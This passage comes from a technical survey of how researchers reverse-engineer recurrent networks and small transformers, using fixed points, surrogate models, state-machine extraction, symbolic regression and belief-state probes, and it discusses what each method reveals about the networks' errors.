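The equations also revealed an unexpected bias towards the beginning and end of a review. The opening words get extra weight because the network's starting state lies off the line, in the region where intensifying words push it. The last words get extra weight because each word's effect starts large and takes about 50 tokens to settle to its lasting value, and the review ends before their effects have settled. The network should therefore tend to misjudge reviews whose opening and ending differ from the overall verdict. On ordinary reviews, though, both kinds of emphasis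 helped slightly. Removing the emphasis on the opening lowered test accuracy by 0.17%, or 68 correct answers. Adding 50 blank tokens at the end, so that the effects of the last words could settle, lowered it by 0.05%, or 20 correct answers. Of the results on sentiment, this comes closest to predicting a new failure, but the experiments did not separately test the reviews on which the failure should occur.

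Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also wrote the recovered mechanism as a formula. They extended the bag-of-words classifier with 400 modifiers whose effects fade exponentially and with extra emphasis on the beginning and end of each review. The extended classifier scored 95.63% on Yelp, compared with 93.57% for the original and 95.84% for the GRU, so the additions closed about 90% of the original's gap to the GRU.

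The vanilla network responded to "awesome" in much the same way with or without "not" in front. The analysis attributed this failure to a missing mechanism, because the network had no clear set of modifier directions. In theory, vanilla networks could implement the mechanism too, so the researchers suspected that they are hard to train.

### Errors from missing mechanisms

Foucault and Meyniel studied missing mechanisms more directly, by comparing their near-optimal gated networks with versions that each lacked one component. They used the original task, with one changing probability, and a harder one in which the probability of the next symbol depended on the previous symbol. The table gives the resulting loss, in percentage points of optimal performance.

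| Missing component | Loss with one changing probability | Loss when the previous symbol matters |
|---|---|---|
| Gates | 5.5 | 11.2 |
| Connections between different units | 2.9 | 18.5 |
| Training of the recurrent weights | 11.0 | 29.9 |

In the simpler task, all three reduced networks made similar errors. The correct response to a sudden change is to give new observations much more weight for a while and then return to small corrections. The networks raised the weight too little after a change and kept it too high the rest of the time. They therefore under-reacted to real changes and over-reacted to chance runs.

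The ungated network also could not properly represent the same estimate at different levels of precision. As in the coin example, a good predictor has to track both its estimate and how precise that estimate is. In the gated networks, the researchers could read out a precision largely separate from the prediction. Without gates, the two were strongly related, with a mutual information (a measure of how much one quantity reveals about the other) of 5.2, compared with 0.7 with gates and 0.6 for the optimal solution.

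Foucault and Meyniel found support for this account by altering the hidden state to change the precision without changing the current prediction. In the complete networks, lower precision led to a larger correction at the next observation, as the theory requires. The effect disappeared in all three reduced versions.

Connections between units mattered most when the previous symbol carried information. Without them, each unit filters the observations independently, and the loss was more than six times as large in the harder task as in the simpler one. The networks without gates improved slowly with size. With 1,000 units they reached 97.6% of optimal in the simpler task, and the trend implied that they would need more than 10,000 to match 11 gated units. The internal analysis explained errors that the comparison had already revealed, but it correctly predicted the effect of the intervention.

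### Agents that update too much or too little

Researchers have also used fixed points to study belief updating in psychiatric disorders. In *Neurocomputational Underpinnings of Suboptimal Beliefs in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), Kumar, Manoogian and colleagues trained recurrent agents on a task from schizophrenia research. An unseen helicopter drops a bag on each trial, and the agent moves a bucket to where it expects the bag to land. In the "change-point" condition, the helicopter jumps to a new position with probability 0.125, so the agent should move the bucket after a large miss. In the "oddball" condition, the helicopter only drifts, but with probability 0.125 a bag lands at a random place, so the agent should ignore a large miss. People with schizophrenia tend to update too little in the change-point condition and too much in the oddball condition.

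The researchers varied how heavily the agent discounted later rewards, how strong its learning signal was, how often random noise disturbed its hidden state, and how much experience it gathered before each weight update. An agent that discounted later rewards heavily showed both of the patients' errors. The researchers then held the cue for each condition constant, set the other inputs to zero, and searched for fixed points from 2,000 starting states. In the change-point condition, agents that performed poorly had fewer unstable fixed points than agents that performed well.

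Kumar and colleagues suggest that the poor performers' dynamics are less flexible. That would fit the three-bit memory network, whose state passed close to an unstable point whenever it switched memories. But the evidence is mainly a correlation across training settings, which doesn't show that adding unstable points would correct the updating. The patients' errors were also already known, so the study offers a possible explanation for them but did not discover them.

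### Rules that adjust weights

The same technique works on networks trained to adjust the weights of other models. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020), Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues analysed recurrent networks that take only the gradient (the slope of the error with respect to a weight) as input and output a change to that weight. They trained one of these networks, called learned optimisers, on each of four tasks, from linear regression to image classification. Each outperformed carefully tuned standard methods on its own task.

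They mainly plotted the weight change against the gradient, with one curve for each internal state. Ordinary gradient descent gives a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. The learned optimisers' curves flattened at large gradients. This is equivalent to gradient clipping, a standard safeguard against excessive steps. Past gradients shifted the curves up or down, as they do with momentum. Momentum is a leaky sum of past gradients, with the same form as the leaky rule for reports. When the gradient was held at zero, the optimisers settled at fixed points, where the eigenvalues gave the rate of the leak. In some cases the main eigenvalue exactly matched the best hand-tuned value for momentum. The optimisers also changed their learning rates over time and in response to the gradients.

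The analysis explained good performance and was not designed to find failures, but one result suggests where to look for them. The amount of clipping depended on how often large gradients occurred in the training task, so an optimiser might respond too weakly to large gradients on another task where they are common and informative.

### Simplifying a network until its equations are readable

An analyst can also simplify the network itself, checking after each change that it still performs as well. Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Concept Learning in the Wild* with NeuroSAT, a network trained to judge whether a logical formula can be made true. Each formula consists of clauses like "x or not-y or not-z", and a solution assigns true or false to every variable so that every clause holds.

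NeuroSAT keeps a vector of 128 numbers for each clause, each variable and each variable's negation. Two LSTMs update these vectors in rounds. Each clause's vector changes in response to messages from the variables in the clause, and each variable's vector changes in response to messages from its clauses and to the vector of its negation. A simple clustering procedure can extract a provisional solution from the vectors, so the network in effect revises a guess until it fits the formula.

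Shoham and colleagues found that two directions accounted for more than 95% of the variation in the vectors. The most important quantity encoded in those directions is known in the field as "support". A variable supports a clause if it alone makes the clause true. If x, y and z are all true, for example, x supports the clause "x or not-y or not-z", because not-y and not-z are false. Flipping a variable that supports many clauses would make all of those clauses false, so high support is a reason for confidence in the variable's current value.

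After identifying these quantities, the researchers replaced the LSTM with a much simpler recurrent network without losing performance. They also trained a small network to reproduce the quantities, and it matched NeuroSAT with 91% fewer parameters. Finally, they rewrote the procedure as an ordinary algorithm. Using one of the quantities in WalkSAT, a classical method that flips variables in unsatisfied clauses, made it reach a solution about 1.5 times faster.

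The simplified versions are good evidence that support and related quantities are enough to solve these formulas, but weaker evidence that NeuroSAT computes its answer in exactly the same way, since different procedures can perform equally well. The work also does not explain why NeuroSAT struggles with general formulas, which is its main known failure and one its developers acknowledged. Shoham and colleagues analysed only randomly generated formulas, where they expected the network to have learned usable concepts.

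## Replacing the network with a small model, a state machine or a formula

Shoham and colleagues simplified NeuroSAT by rebuilding its parts. An analyst can also leave a network unchanged, record its responses to many inputs, and fit a surrogate model to the inputs and responses. This works even when the network's equations are unreadable or unavailable. Psychologists and neuroscientists developed much of the method to study people and animals.

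The surrogate is usually a small recurrent network, a state machine or a formula.

| Surrogate | What the analyst supplies | What the analyst gets | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small recurrent network | Sequences of inputs, with the choices or choice probabilities that followed | An update rule with a few variables | Scarce data; rules that depend on more variables than the surrogate has |
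| State machine | Strings of symbols, with a yes-or-no answer to each | A list of states and the move that each symbol causes | Irregular behaviour, or counting without limit |
| Formula | Values of chosen variables, with the network's numerical output | An equation | The search returns an equation even when no simple one fits |

Any of them may match the network on the recorded inputs and still go wrong on new ones.

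### Networks with one to four units

Ji-An and colleagues fitted recurrent networks to the choices of monkeys, rats, mice and people in six reward-learning tasks. In the simplest task, reversal learning, a monkey repeatedly chooses between two actions. One is rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%, and at some point these probabilities swap without warning. On each trial, the network receives the monkey's previous action and whether it earned a reward, and outputs a probability for each possible next action. Training maximises the probability the network assigns to the monkey's actual choices, so the network learns to predict those choices, including mistakes, rather than to earn rewards.

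These networks are GRUs, most with one to four units. A one-unit network summarises all past trials in a single number. The researchers compared the networks with more than 30 handwritten models from psychology and neuroscience. On trials not used for fitting, the networks predicted the animals' choices better than every handwritten model with the same number of variables. Two units were enough for reversal learning and four for the hardest animal task, and larger networks did no better.

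The number of units at which accuracy stops improving estimates how many quantities the subject keeps track of. For people, who did more complex tasks, the best networks had 5 to 20 units. The estimate can be too low if data are scarce or one of the quantities changes very slowly, and too high if the network needs extra units to reproduce a strongly curved rule.

A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable weights, whereas the handwritten models have 2 to 10 parameters, so the networks need more data. They needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to outperform the handwritten models and did worse with less, but the experiments on people had only 150 to 200 trials per person. Ji-An and colleagues therefore used knowledge distillation. They trained a larger "teacher" network on all the subjects together, with a label for each subject, and then trained a tiny "student" network to match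 the teacher's probabilities for one subject, because a probability such as 0.7 is more informative than a single choice. In the hardest animal task, the students beat the best handwritten model with 350 trials per subject, whereas networks trained without a teacher needed 3,000.

The shortage of data matters less for artificial systems, because an analyst can run a trained agent for as many trials as needed and usually read its choice probabilities directly.

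### Reading the fitted rule

For a one-unit network, a phase portrait of the log-odds of choosing one action over the other shows the whole update rule. In reversal learning, the portrait has four curves, one for each combination of action and reward.

Ji-An and colleagues compared a monkey's phase portrait with those of two handwritten rules. One, from reinforcement learning, keeps a value for each action and moves that value a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest reward. The other is Bayesian and tracks the probability that the first action is currently the better one.

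| Feature of the portrait | Value-learning rule | Bayesian rule | Network fitted to the monkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a choice earns nothing | Preference drifts towards indifference | Preference moves as if the other action had paid | Preference drifts towards indifference |
| After a disfavoured action pays | Large change | Small change | Large change |

The change in the Bayesian column is small because the portrait plots preferences between actions, which in this Bayesian model are proportional to the probability and not to its log-odds. The Bayesian reference's steps are constant in log-odds, but the same steps shrink near 0 and 1 when measured in probability. An analyst who has only choice data must therefore decide how beliefs turn into choices before comparing the portrait with a reference.

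The monkey's portrait mostly resembled that of value learning, but it had features that all the handwritten models lacked. Its curves bent, which means the learning rate depended on the current preference. Rewards also pushed the monkey further towards one action than towards the other.

The state of a two-unit network can be plotted as a point on a plane, with arrows showing how each kind of trial moves it. In the two-unit network trained on a monkey's choices, the value of an unrewarded action drifted towards the value of the other action. In standard models, it drifts towards zero. Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to a handwritten model. After an unrewarded choice, Q₁ changes by α(Q₂ − Q₁), where Q₁ is the value of the chosen action, Q₂ is the value of the alternative, and α is a fixed fraction. The revised model predicted the monkey's choices better than the standard version and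 nearly as well as the network. This is stronger evidence for the drift than the plot alone, because the drift improved predictions in a model that did not otherwise depend on the network.

Plots stop being practical beyond two variables, so the researchers used what they call dynamical regression. For each kind of input, they approximate the change in each preference by a linear equation:

ΔPᵢ ≈ β₀ + β₁P₁ + β₂P₂ + … + β_d P_d

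The constant β₀ measures how much the input changes Pᵢ regardless of the current preferences. The coefficient on Pᵢ measures how fast Pᵢ fades, and the other coefficients measure how the preferences affect each other. For example, the leaky rule L' = 0.5L + evidence gives β₀ = 1.386 for a report of A and a coefficient of −0.5 on L.

A linear equation, however, hides any nonlinearity in the rule. For example, the capped rule's log-odds stop at 2.773. If an analyst records its response to a report of A at each of its five possible log-odds and weights them equally, the regression returns β₀ = 1.109 and a coefficient of −0.2. This looks like a leak that keeps 80% of the old belief at each step, although the capped rule has no leak. The order test described earlier would reveal the mistake.

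### An agent trained on rewards

Ji-An and colleagues also analysed an artificial agent, a 48-unit LSTM trained to maximise reward in a "two-stage" task. Action A1 leads to place S1 with probability 0.8 and to place S2 with probability 0.2, and action A2 does the reverse. One place gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these two probabilities have a 0.025 chance of swapping on each trial. The agent earned an average of 0.64 rewards per trial. Choosing at random would earn 0.5, and an agent that always knew the better action would earn 0.68.

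Earlier work had taken such an agent for a model-based learner, which keeps a value for each place and uses its knowledge of where actions lead to choose between them. The evidence included how often the agent repeated its last action after each kind of trial. Suppose the agent chooses A1, lands in S2 by chance and receives a reward. A model-based learner would then favour A2, because A2 usually leads to S2, while a learner that ignored where its actions lead would repeat A1. But a Bayesian agent would also move towards A2, so this pattern cannot distinguish it from a model-based learner.

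The Bayesian reference for this task is the familiar 0.8 source with a flip probability of H = 0.025. The agent has to infer which place is currently more likely to give a reward. A reward at S1 is four times as likely if S1 is the better place, and so is the absence of a reward at S2, so either event adds 1.386 to the log-odds that S1 is better. In the simplest model-based rule that Ji-An and colleagues fitted, an unrewarded trial only moves the preference towards indifference. Starting from even odds, an unrewarded visit to S2 therefore raises a Bayesian agent's preference for A1 but leaves this model-based learner's preference unchanged.

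The researchers plotted the agent's choice log-odds, then fitted Bayesian and model-based rules to its behaviour and compared the plots. The agent closely resembled the Bayesian rule but not the model-based ones. It also differed from animals doing the same task. Partway through training, the agent resembled none of the known rules, so the resemblance to the Bayesian rule holds only for the finished agent.

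The match was not exact, because a Bayesian portrait has one curve for each kind of trial and the agent's had several roughly parallel curves. The same outcome could change the same starting preference by different amounts, depending on what had happened earlier. Ji-An and colleagues call this a "history effect" and attribute it to the way the agent represents past inputs.

The probability that S1 is the better place contains all the useful information from past trials, because the payoff and swap probabilities never change. The agent is therefore making errors when it responds differently from the same preference, whereas such differences improved accuracy in Foucault and Meyniel's task, where the probabilities changed. The portrait predicts that the agent will adjust too much or too little after particular sequences of outcomes, even when its current preference is right. These errors probably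 reduce its reward only slightly. Its average reward was only 0.04 below that of an agent that always knows the better action, and part of this gap is unavoidable because any agent needs several trials to detect a swap.

A surrogate with only one variable would have missed the history effect, because it would have averaged the parallel curves into one. The researchers found the effect because they plotted every trial of the agent alongside the fitted rules.

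*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) gives a theoretical reason for the agent's near-Bayesian behaviour. Training draws many versions of a task at random, so it favours the strategy with the best average result across the possible hidden facts, and that strategy uses Bayesian updates. The paper also describes the learned strategy as a state machine in the agent's memory. Two histories that lead to the same state should have the same effect on later behaviour, and the history effect departs from this ideal.

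### Recovery tests

A feature of a fitted surrogate may come from the fitting procedure instead of the system being studied. To check, the analyst simulates data from a known rule, fits the surrogate to those data, and compares the result with that rule. For example, data from plain addition should give horizontal lines, and data from the leaky rule should give sloping ones. If the procedure also gave sloping lines for plain addition, a slope fitted to a real network would not be evidence of a leak.

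Ji-An and colleagues ran this test with simulated value learners and Bayesian agents. The small networks predicted the simulated choices as well as the true rules did, and the best network had as many units as the true rule had variables.

Recovery tests can also show which rules a surrogate cannot represent. *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks* (Liu, Geadah and Pillow, 2025) studies how mice learn to report which side an image appears on. In its surrogate, a few decision weights determine how the image affects the choice, and a neural network computes how those weights change after each trial. One version of the network uses only the current trial and the current weights. Another has a recurrent memory, so it can represent "non-Markovian" rules, in which the update also depends on earlier trials.

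The researchers simulated a learner that made larger updates after three rewarded trials than after three unrewarded ones. The version with memory recovered this difference, but the memoryless version showed none, so an analyst using only the memoryless version would have wrongly concluded that history did not matter. On data from real mice, the version with memory best predicted the choices of new animals. It also showed larger updates after runs of rewarded trials, and the gap widened as the researchers took more past trials into account.

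When Liu and colleagues mixed simulated learners that followed different rules, their method recovered a rule in between. A surrogate fitted to pooled data may therefore describe no individual in the pool, and the same could happen if an analyst pools several training runs of a network. Liu and colleagues also caution that two-way choices constrain the rule only loosely, so different rules can fit about equally well. They therefore repeated each fit from several random starting points. A successful recovery test shows only that the method can find a certain kind of rule, and the real system may follow a different kind.

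Hybrid models can narrow down which part of a handwritten rule is wrong. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) starts from a reinforcement-learning model and replaces its parts with neural networks. The data came from 862 people who chose repeatedly among four options with drifting payoffs. For people the models had not been fitted to, the best handwritten model predicted 60.6% of choices and a general recurrent network predicted 68.3%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

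The researchers then replaced the handwritten update formulas with neural networks that received the same inputs but could learn any function of them. Accuracy rose only to 60.8%, which was not a significant improvement, and the learned update for rewards was close to the original straight line, so the shape of the update was not what had limited accuracy. Eckstein and colleagues concluded that people keep a richer memory of past trials than one running value per option. They also simulated data from each model and confirmed that their comparison could identify which model had generated the data.

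The form of a GRU's equations restricts the rules that a network of one or two units can express. For more complex behaviour, Ji-An and colleagues suggest trying other designs, such as the disentangled recurrent networks that Miller and colleagues introduced in 2023. The training of these networks encourages each unit to carry a separate quantity.

### Extracting a state machine

A state machine has a finite list of states. Each symbol it reads moves it from one state to another, and each state has an answer attached, such as "accept" or "reject". It is an update rule for a belief that can take only a limited number of values.

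For example, the log-odds under the capped rule can only be −2.773, −1.386, 0, 1.386 or 2.773, so a machine with five states reproduces the rule exactly. A report of A moves the machine up one state and a report of B moves it down one, except that A leaves the top state unchanged and B leaves the bottom state unchanged. If the states with positive log-odds are the accepting states, the machine accepts a string of reports when the rule favours A. No finite state machine can reproduce plain addition, because the lead of one answer over the other can grow without limit.

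Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, extract state machines from recurrent networks that accept or reject strings. They use L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns by asking two kinds of question:

- A membership query asks whether the network accepts a particular string. The analyst runs the network to find out.
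- An equivalence query asks whether a proposed machine gives the same answer as the network on every string. If it does not, L* needs a counterexample, meaning a string on which the two disagree.

L* assigns two strings to the same state unless it finds a continuation that separates them. Under the capped rule, "A, A" and "A, A, A" lead to the same state. Under plain addition, the continuation "B, B" separates them, because "A, A, B, B" ends in a tie while "A, A, A, B, B" still favours A.

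Nobody can answer an equivalence query by trying every string, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer using the network's hidden states. They divide the space of hidden states into regions, starting with a single region, and treat each region as one state of a second machine. A program explores this machine alongside the one L* proposed. When the two machines classify a string differently, the program runs the network on that string. If the L* machine is wrong, L* uses the string as a counterexample to revise it. If the second machine is wrong, the program splits a region and restarts the comparison.

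Every counterexample this procedure finds is a real difference between the proposed machine and the network, but the final machine may still differ from the network on some inputs, because the two machines can agree with each other and both be wrong.

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on 54 networks that they had trained on strings from randomly generated state machines. In 36 cases, it returned exactly the machine that the training data came from. In one case, it stopped too early and returned a two-state machine that matched the network poorly.

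The method also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. One LSTM, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Random testing found no errors in 400 seconds. The test strings came from the same generator as the training strings, so the test score was weak evidence about other kinds of strings.

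These three strings all begin with a digit and end in ".ne" plus one more letter. The network correctly rejected "0ch.nom" and "9s.not", which also begin with a digit and lack an @ sign. Three errors do not establish a systematic failure, but an analyst could test for one by generating many more strings of both kinds and checking whether the errors follow this pattern.

The search for a surrogate found real errors, but the extracted machine did not help describe them. After 178 seconds it had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small machine could represent what the network had learned.

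In another test, two networks had to accept strings only if every opening parenthesis had a matching closing one. Both classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Each machine that L* proposed was correct up to some depth of nesting, and each counterexample added one more level, up to a depth of eight. For one of the networks, the search then found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. No finite machine can handle unlimited nesting, for the same reason that none can reproduce plain addition. If a network learned to count properly, a machine extracted from it would still fail beyond some depth, and an analyst could mistake that failure for the network's own.

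L* also does not tolerate noise, and on networks with complicated behaviour it takes a long time to run and produces very large machines. Accept-or-reject answers do not show how confident the network is, so beliefs of 0.55 and 0.95 look the same until some continuation of the input produces different answers. However, membership queries need only the network's answers, and the theory behind them also supplies tests for systems whose internals cannot be inspected.

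### Fitting a formula

Symbolic regression combines building blocks such as addition, division and sines to find a short equation that fits an output well from chosen variables. Ji-An and colleagues applied it to a two-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices, which led them to the drift rule described above.

*Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes a related approach, searching for short computer programs that serve as strategies for reward-learning tasks and trading a program's simplicity against its performance. It argues that strategies found with recurrent networks are often too hard to interpret. However, its programs solve the task rather than describe what a particular network does.

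Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used symbolic regression to study a transformer that predicts orbits. They trained the 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each training sequence listed the positions of up to ten planets and their star at regular intervals, and the transformer had to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

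Kepler could predict planetary orbits from their geometric shapes, and Newton later explained those orbits by a force. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the transformer had learned anything like Newton's explanation, so they fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, and r is the distance between them.

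The researchers first gave the transformer the correct force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 simulated solar systems to predict the strength of the force, and used symbolic regression to express its predictions in terms of the true masses and distances. They repeated the regression on five random samples of solar systems and got a different law each time.

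| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5 do not include the planet's distance from its star. The masses of the planet and star stay the same throughout an orbit, so these formulas imply a constant force. Under Newton's law, the force falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. A network that followed one of these formulas would therefore make its largest errors on elongated orbits, where the distance varies most.

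Symbolic regression returns the best expression it finds even when no simple one describes the data, so we should not take such predictions too literally. The strange formulas are good evidence that the fine-tuned transformer did not apply Newton's law, but much weaker evidence that it applied the formulas in the table. Vafa and colleagues say only that it extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample.

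As a check, they also gave a simple model the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted the forces well, and symbolic regression on its output recovered Newton's law for every sample, so the regression could find the law when a model's predictions followed it. The comparison favours the simple model, though, because the transformer had to infer the masses. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so the positions alone could not determine the force. To compensate, the researchers supplied the correct force at two points in every test sequence. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion reveals more about both masses. Symbolic regression then gave a force proportional to m₁/e^r, which is still wrong.

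These formulas describe how the transformer generalises when fine-tuned on a small number of force measurements. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so the formulas are not the rule the original transformer used to predict positions. The predicted failure therefore concerns new physics tasks, and the transformer could still predict orbits accurately, much as Kepler could without a theory of force.

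Vafa and colleagues found similar behaviour outside physics. In one experiment, networks read sequences of steps along a line with five positions. The researchers fine-tuned each network on many small datasets in which the correct answer depended only on the final position. They then measured how consistent its answers were for sequences that ended in the same place, on a scale from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one. An LSTM scored 0.782 and a transformer 0.483. Both networks always output legal next steps, but the route to a position affected their answers, much as earlier inputs affected the reward-trained agent.

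Networks trained on the board game Othello tended to group together different boards that allowed the same legal next moves. One network, fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, often placed pieces wrongly but still produced a board with the correct legal next moves. L* would separate two such boards once it found a sequence of further moves that was legal on only one. The networks may have grouped these boards together because they had been trained to predict only the next move.

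The orbit result may depend on how the researchers set up the transformer. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained the transformer to choose the right one. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) argues that this breaks spatial smoothness, because the transformer has to treat neighbouring bins as separate categories. It reports that transformers can learn the Newtonian model if their design builds in smoothness, stability and a focus on recent positions. It also reports that the length of the past sequence a transformer receives controls which model it learns. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a different kind of network, with Newton's laws of motion built into its architecture. The strange formulas therefore come from one training set-up and do not show that transformers in general cannot learn the law.

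## How transformers store and update beliefs

Vafa and colleagues changed their transformer's weights to find out what it had learned about forces. An analyst can also leave the weights unchanged and read the residual stream while the transformer does its original task. The results are easiest to check when the training data come from a process simple enough for a computer to calculate the correct belief after every token, so most of this research uses small transformers and artificial data.

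### A map from the residual stream to beliefs

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves randomly between hidden states and emits a token at each step, and an observer sees only the tokens. Their main example, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the current state's own token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

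This is the earlier problem of a fact that can change, but with three possible values instead of two. An observer who starts with equal probabilities should assign 0.85 to the first state after seeing one A. Because the state may then change, this probability falls to 0.773 before the next observation. A second A would raise it to 0.975, while a B would lower it to 0.355 and make the second state the most likely, at 0.593.

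Because the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each new token moves every point in the triangle. An A, for example, squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted copy near the first corner. A sequence of tokens produces copies within copies, so the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. A network that had learned only rough beliefs would be unlikely to reproduce the fractal's fine detail.

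The transformer had four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers, and it read up to ten tokens. Shai and colleagues recorded its residual stream for every possible sequence and used linear regression to fit

b ≈ Wa + c

where a is the list of 64 numbers, b is the correct set of three probabilities, and W and c are the same for all sequences. When they plotted Wa + c, the fractal appeared.

A regression with 64 inputs can produce a pattern that isn't there, so the researchers ran several checks. The map, fitted to 20% of the data, still recovered the fractal from the other 80%. When they shuffled the correct beliefs among the sequences, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, which matters because Hennig and colleagues could partly read beliefs out of untrained networks.

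A transformer's beliefs are sometimes spread across its layers. A second process emitted two random bits and then a third bit, which was 1 if the first two differed and 0 if they matched. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it does help predict the third, so a good predictor has to keep it. Shai and colleagues could not recover the correct beliefs from any single layer, but they could from all the layers together. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between the correct beliefs well (R² = 0.95) and distances between the correct next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). An analyst who read only the final layer would have wrongly concluded that the transformer had discarded the information.

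These results establish what the transformer's belief is at each position, but not how it gets from one belief to the next. Shai and colleagues note that they did not test whether the transformer uses these representations to carry out Bayesian updating.

### How attention adds up evidence

Piotrowski and colleagues studied how single-layer transformers update beliefs. They trained the transformers on many versions of Mess3, varying the probability x of moving to each of the other states and the probability α that a state emits its own token.

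Because attention works in parallel, a single layer has no previous belief to update. What it can do is add up a separate contribution from each token:

belief ≈ π + Σ [P(state now | that token) − π]

Here π is the starting belief, one third for each state, and the sum runs over all tokens so far. Each bracket is the correction an observer would make after seeing only that token.

Old tokens count for less because the state may have changed since. In Mess3, each further step multiplies a token's correction by 1 − 3x. For a fact with two values, the corresponding factor is 1 − 2H, the optimal leak near even odds. The trained transformers had learned this discount, as their attention weight on a token n places back was roughly proportional to (1 − 3x)^n, almost regardless of the tokens in the sequence. The vectors that attention carried from tokens A, B and C pointed towards the three corners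 of a triangle, as the formula requires.

The discount is correct, but Bayes' rule does not combine evidence by simple addition. The table shows the probability of the first state for x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, one of the settings that Piotrowski and colleagues studied.

| Tokens so far | Bayesian reference | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| A, A | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| A, A, A | 0.788 | 0.827 |
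| A long run of A | 0.818 | 0.926 |
| A long run of A, then B | 0.429 | 0.526 |

In the sum, a new A adds 0.267 to the first state's probability regardless of the other tokens. Under Bayes' rule, an A adds less when the first state is already the most likely. The sum therefore gives too much weight to tokens that agree. After a long run of As, a single B should make the first and second states equally likely, at 0.429 each, but the sum gives them 0.526 and 0.437. In Shai and colleagues' version of Mess3, where the evidence is stronger, two As would give the first state an impossible probability of 1.29.

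The points that the sum can reach also form a fractal, but its shape is visibly different from the Bayesian one's. Piotrowski and colleagues found this second fractal in the residual stream just after attention. The match was closest for α between 0.2 and 0.6 and gradually worsened outside that range.

The feed-forward network that follows attention corrects most of the error. It processes each position separately, stretching some regions of the first fractal and compressing others until the result matches the Bayesian one. In the table's example, it would have to turn 0.926 into 0.818. This can work only if attention sends histories that call for different beliefs to different points, because the feed-forward network cannot separate histories that have already merged. Piotrowski and colleagues have no formula for the correction, so their account of the update is precise only as far as the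 attention step. An analyst who stopped there would predict that the transformer becomes overconfident after long runs, although the feed-forward network removes most of that overconfidence.

Their theory did correctly predict another failure, which occurs when x is above 1/3 and 1 − 3x is therefore negative. At x = 0.5, for example, the process changes state at every step. An A is then evidence for the first state now, against it one step later and for it again two steps later. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single attention head (one set of attention weights with its own vectors) cannot reproduce these alternating signs. Two heads can if they carry opposite vectors and one handles even distances while the other handles odd ones.

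As predicted, transformers with one head formed an incomplete version of the belief geometry in experiments at x = 0.5, and made worse predictions. Transformers with two heads recovered the full geometry, and their heads divided the work in the predicted way. But the comparison used average prediction error, so it does not show which sequences a one-head transformer fails on.

### Tasks with known posteriors

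Mess3 is one fixed process, and a network could in principle learn its details by heart. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, designed tasks that give the network a new problem in every sequence. They call these tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels". A computer can calculate the correct posterior at every step, and there are far too many possible problems for a network to memorise. Three of the tasks compare different types of network:

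- In the matching task, a random rule pairs 20 inputs with 20 outputs and reveals one pair at a time. The correct belief about the next output is an equal probability for every output not yet used.
- In the tracking task, a hidden Markov model with five states emits symbols. Each sequence begins with a description of a new model, and the network has to use it to predict the symbols.
- In the recall task, the network reads a list of cues and their targets, then has to give the right target when a cue reappears.

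The researchers tested a transformer, an LSTM, a plain feed-forward network that received the whole sequence at once, and Mamba, a newer recurrent architecture whose input sets the coefficients of its state update. For the first two tasks, they measured the difference, in bits, between the uncertainty of each network's predictions and the correct uncertainty.

| Network | Matching: error in bits | Tracking: error in bits | Recall: correct answers |
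|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | at chance |

A network can have the right amount of uncertainty and still have the wrong beliefs, for example if it gives one of two outcomes a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.8. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared the transformers' full probability distributions with the correct ones in the matching and tracking tasks, and found only tiny differences.

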